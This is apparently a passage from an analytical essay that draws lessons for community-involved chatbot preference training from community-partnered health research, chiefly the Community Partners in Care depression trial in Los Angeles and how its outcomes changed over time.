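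These rights can conflict with the other partner's rules. *Navigating University Openness in Research Policy Inconsistent with Indigenous Data Sovereignty* discusses an agreement that lets a Band refuse publication of findings it considers harmful. This appears to conflict with the university's commitment to academic freedom. The researchers accepted the risk partly because their data weren't very sensitive and they expected tribal review to improve their work. A company that gave a community a veto over a model's release would face a similar conflict with its release schedule.

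The near-zero correlation between tribal approval and reported outcomes is a weak argument against approval. One purpose of a veto is to stop harmful studies, and a survey of funded projects would miss the studies that a board had stopped, which are the cases where approval mattered most. A nation's right to decide also doesn't depend on whether its decisions improve health scores.

### A randomised trial of joint planning

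Community Partners in Care, a trial in Los Angeles, avoided many of the surveys' problems by assigning programmes at random to plan together or to receive support separately. Wells, Jones and colleagues (2013) report its six-month results in *Community-Partnered Cluster-Randomized Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Community Engagement and Planning*. The trial covered South Los Angeles and Hollywood-Metro, two areas with high unemployment and homelessness. The organisers held community meetings to find out where people with depression went for help, then recruited churches, parks, hair salons and exercise clubs as well as clinics and homeless services.

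A council of community and academic members ran the trial. Researchers paired programmes of similar size, location and clientele, then randomly assigned one programme in each pair to each approach. Council members supplied the numbers used to start the random draw. In the end, 95 programmes took part.

Programmes in both groups received the same toolkit for improving depression care. It included guides to assessment, medication, cognitive behavioural therapy (a form of talking therapy) and case management. The difference was in how they learned to use it:

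- Under Resources for Services, experts offered training to individual programmes, mostly through ten webinars in each area.
- Under Community Engagement and Planning, the programmes' administrators met every two weeks for five months. Community and academic members led the meetings together, with equal authority. The administrators adapted the training to their area, wrote a plan for working together and changed it as problems came up.

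The planning group in South Los Angeles chose to focus on preparing local people to train others, while the one in Hollywood-Metro chose to review cases together to see where the training needed to change.

The researchers then screened 4,440 of the programmes' clients and enrolled 1,246 who had symptoms of depression. Their main analysis covered 1,018 people, of whom 87% were Latino or African American and 74% lived below the poverty line. Only 759 completed the six-month telephone survey, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. These were the main results:

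| Six months after the start | Joint planning | Separate support | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor mental-health quality of life | 44.1% | 51.4% | Yes |
| Probable depression | 61.7% | 67.0% | No |
| Mental wellness | 45.9% | 33.6% | Yes |
| Physically active | 49.6% | 40.3% | Yes |
| Homeless or at high risk of it | 29.7% | 39.8% | Yes |
| Working for pay | 24.7% | 23.5% | No |
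| Hospital stay for mental health or substance use | 5.8% | 10.5% | Yes |

The trial's two primary outcomes were quality of life and probable depression. With joint planning, about one fewer client in every 14 had a poor quality-of-life score. Probable depression was also somewhat less common, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Community members had asked the researchers to measure wellness, physical activity, employment and homelessness. Three of those four improved more than either primary outcome. A trial that measured only depression would have found no clear benefit. This supports letting a community help choose how to test its chatbot, although each extra measure adds a chance of a false positive. The researchers corrected for multiple tests only on the two primary outcomes.

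### What happened after six months

The benefits were much less clear a year after the start. Chung, Ong and colleagues (2014), in *12-Month Outcomes of Community Engagement Versus Technical Assistance*, report that 44.3% of the joint-planning group and 50.8% of the separate-support group had a poor quality of life. The difference was statistically significant in the planned comparison at 12 months, but not when the researchers measured change since the start or made different assumptions about missing answers. Hospital stays were nearly equal, at 4.9% and 4.7%. The researchers conclude that joint planning had no consistent effect on either outcome at 12 months.

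The six-month result depends partly on a cut-off. The trial counted clients as having a poor quality of life if they scored 40 or less on a mental-health scale. The average scores at six months were 40.3 with joint planning and 39.7 with separate support, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When averages are this close to the cut-off, a small shift in scores can move a noticeable number of people across it. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.6 points would move about 3 people in 100 across it, but the difference in the raw data was 8 in 100. Joint planning may have helped people near the cut-off more than others, or chance may have enlarged the gap.

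The same thing could happen in a test of a chatbot. If a clinic counted answers rated at least four stars out of five as acceptable, a tiny improvement in the average rating could look like a large rise in acceptable answers. Reporting both the average rating and the share of acceptable answers would prevent this.

After the six-month results, community partners asked for later surveys to cover more about housing, money and satisfaction with life. Barceló, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Sector Assessment and Client-Perception of Social Need at Long-Term Follow-Up*, analyzed the survey taken three years after the start, which 600 of 1,004 eligible clients answered. About 28% reported needing housing help they did not receive, and 33% reported the same for employment, financial or legal problems. Joint planning made no clear difference to these figures, or to whether anyone had asked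 clients about such needs. The analysis was exploratory and many clients did not respond, so it can't rule out a modest lasting benefit.

### Why the trial doesn't isolate shared decisions

Programmes were assigned at random, so the results are unlikely to reflect better programmes choosing joint planning. But the two groups differed in more than who made the decisions. Programmes that planned together received more hours of training, and more of their staff took part. Their administrators also received lists of the clients enrolled in the study, and almost none of the other administrators did. Any of these differences could have improved care even without shared power.

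Community members also influenced the separate-support group, because they had helped to adapt its toolkit and design the trial. The trial therefore compared more participation with less, and may have understated the total value of participation. It had no usual-care group, so it can't show how much either approach improved on usual care. The leaders also had a long history of partnership in these two areas, and a newcomer might not get the same result.

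*Study protocol for type II hybrid implementation-effectiveness trial* describes a trial in Vietnam that could answer some of these objections. It compares three ways to introduce depression care in community health stations: the usual approach, extra supervision, and a collaborative that adapts the Los Angeles planning method. The group with extra supervision should help show whether more professional support is enough. But the collaborative also includes a separate method for improving quality, so the trial won't completely isolate the effect of shared decisions.

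### Digital tools from health partnerships

Health partnerships have also begun to build software. FAITH!, a partnership between Mayo Clinic researchers and African American churches in Minnesota, developed a phone app about heart health with church members.

Comparing churches that had an app designed through such a partnership with churches that had no app would not separate the partnership's effect from the app's, because an app that researchers designed alone might also do better than nothing. A trial would have to compare the partnership's app with one that researchers designed alone. The partnership's app offered lessons and ways to track diet and exercise, and nobody fine-tuned a language model for it. PiPrO, the proposal to learn how much weight to give patients' and physicians' judgments, is closer to preference training, but its researchers tested it only in a simulation.

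### What carries over to preference data

The largest effect in the 2015 review came from programmes that local people delivered. This result is the hardest to apply to fine-tuning because a chatbot delivers its own advice, whoever judged its answers during training. A clinic could ask a trusted neighbour to introduce the chatbot to patients, which might well increase its use, but the neighbour could also introduce an untuned model. A trial should therefore use the same introduction for every model. Otherwise, researchers may attribute the neighbour's influence to the training data.

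Choosing prompts and comparing responses is more like helping to design a programme. The estimates for design were smaller, and the review couldn't distinguish collaboration from consultation. The 59% figure describes changes in health behaviour, mostly compared with programmes that differed in several ways, so it doesn't predict how often people would choose a community's model over another.

The Los Angeles administrators had more practical control than most annotators will have, because they ran the services they were planning for and could change them as problems came up. Annotators who find a bad answer in a finished chatbot usually have to wait for the developer to retrain it. A partnership that could change the prompts, order a new training run and withhold the model would be much closer to what the trial tested.

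The trial is more encouraging about representation. The people at the planning meetings were mostly administrators, while the researchers measured the health of the organisations' clients. So there is some evidence that organisations can make joint decisions that help people who weren't at the meetings, at least for a few months. However, clients could go to other services if they disliked a programme, and people who use a clinic's only chatbot may not have that option.

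Health programmes and preference training also define success differently. A vaccination programme tries to change what people do and succeeds if more of them get vaccinated, while preference training changes the model to suit what people already like. People can prefer worse treatment, as with antibiotics for colds in Bangalore, so a clinic should measure patients' health as well as their preferences.

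Researchers can tell from vaccination records that a programme failed, even if all the participants liked the meetings. The health trials offer little guidance on questions that records like these cannot settle, such as who should hear a diagnosis first.

The health trials' methods apply to fine-tuning better than their results do. Giving both groups the same toolkit is like starting every model from the same weights, and pairing similar programmes before randomly assigning them would work equally well with clinics. Testing again after a year would also matter, because local services close, treatment guidelines change and people revise their opinions while a model's weights stay the same. A community's chatbot could do well at six months and badly at 12 if the partnership had ended and nobody was updating it.
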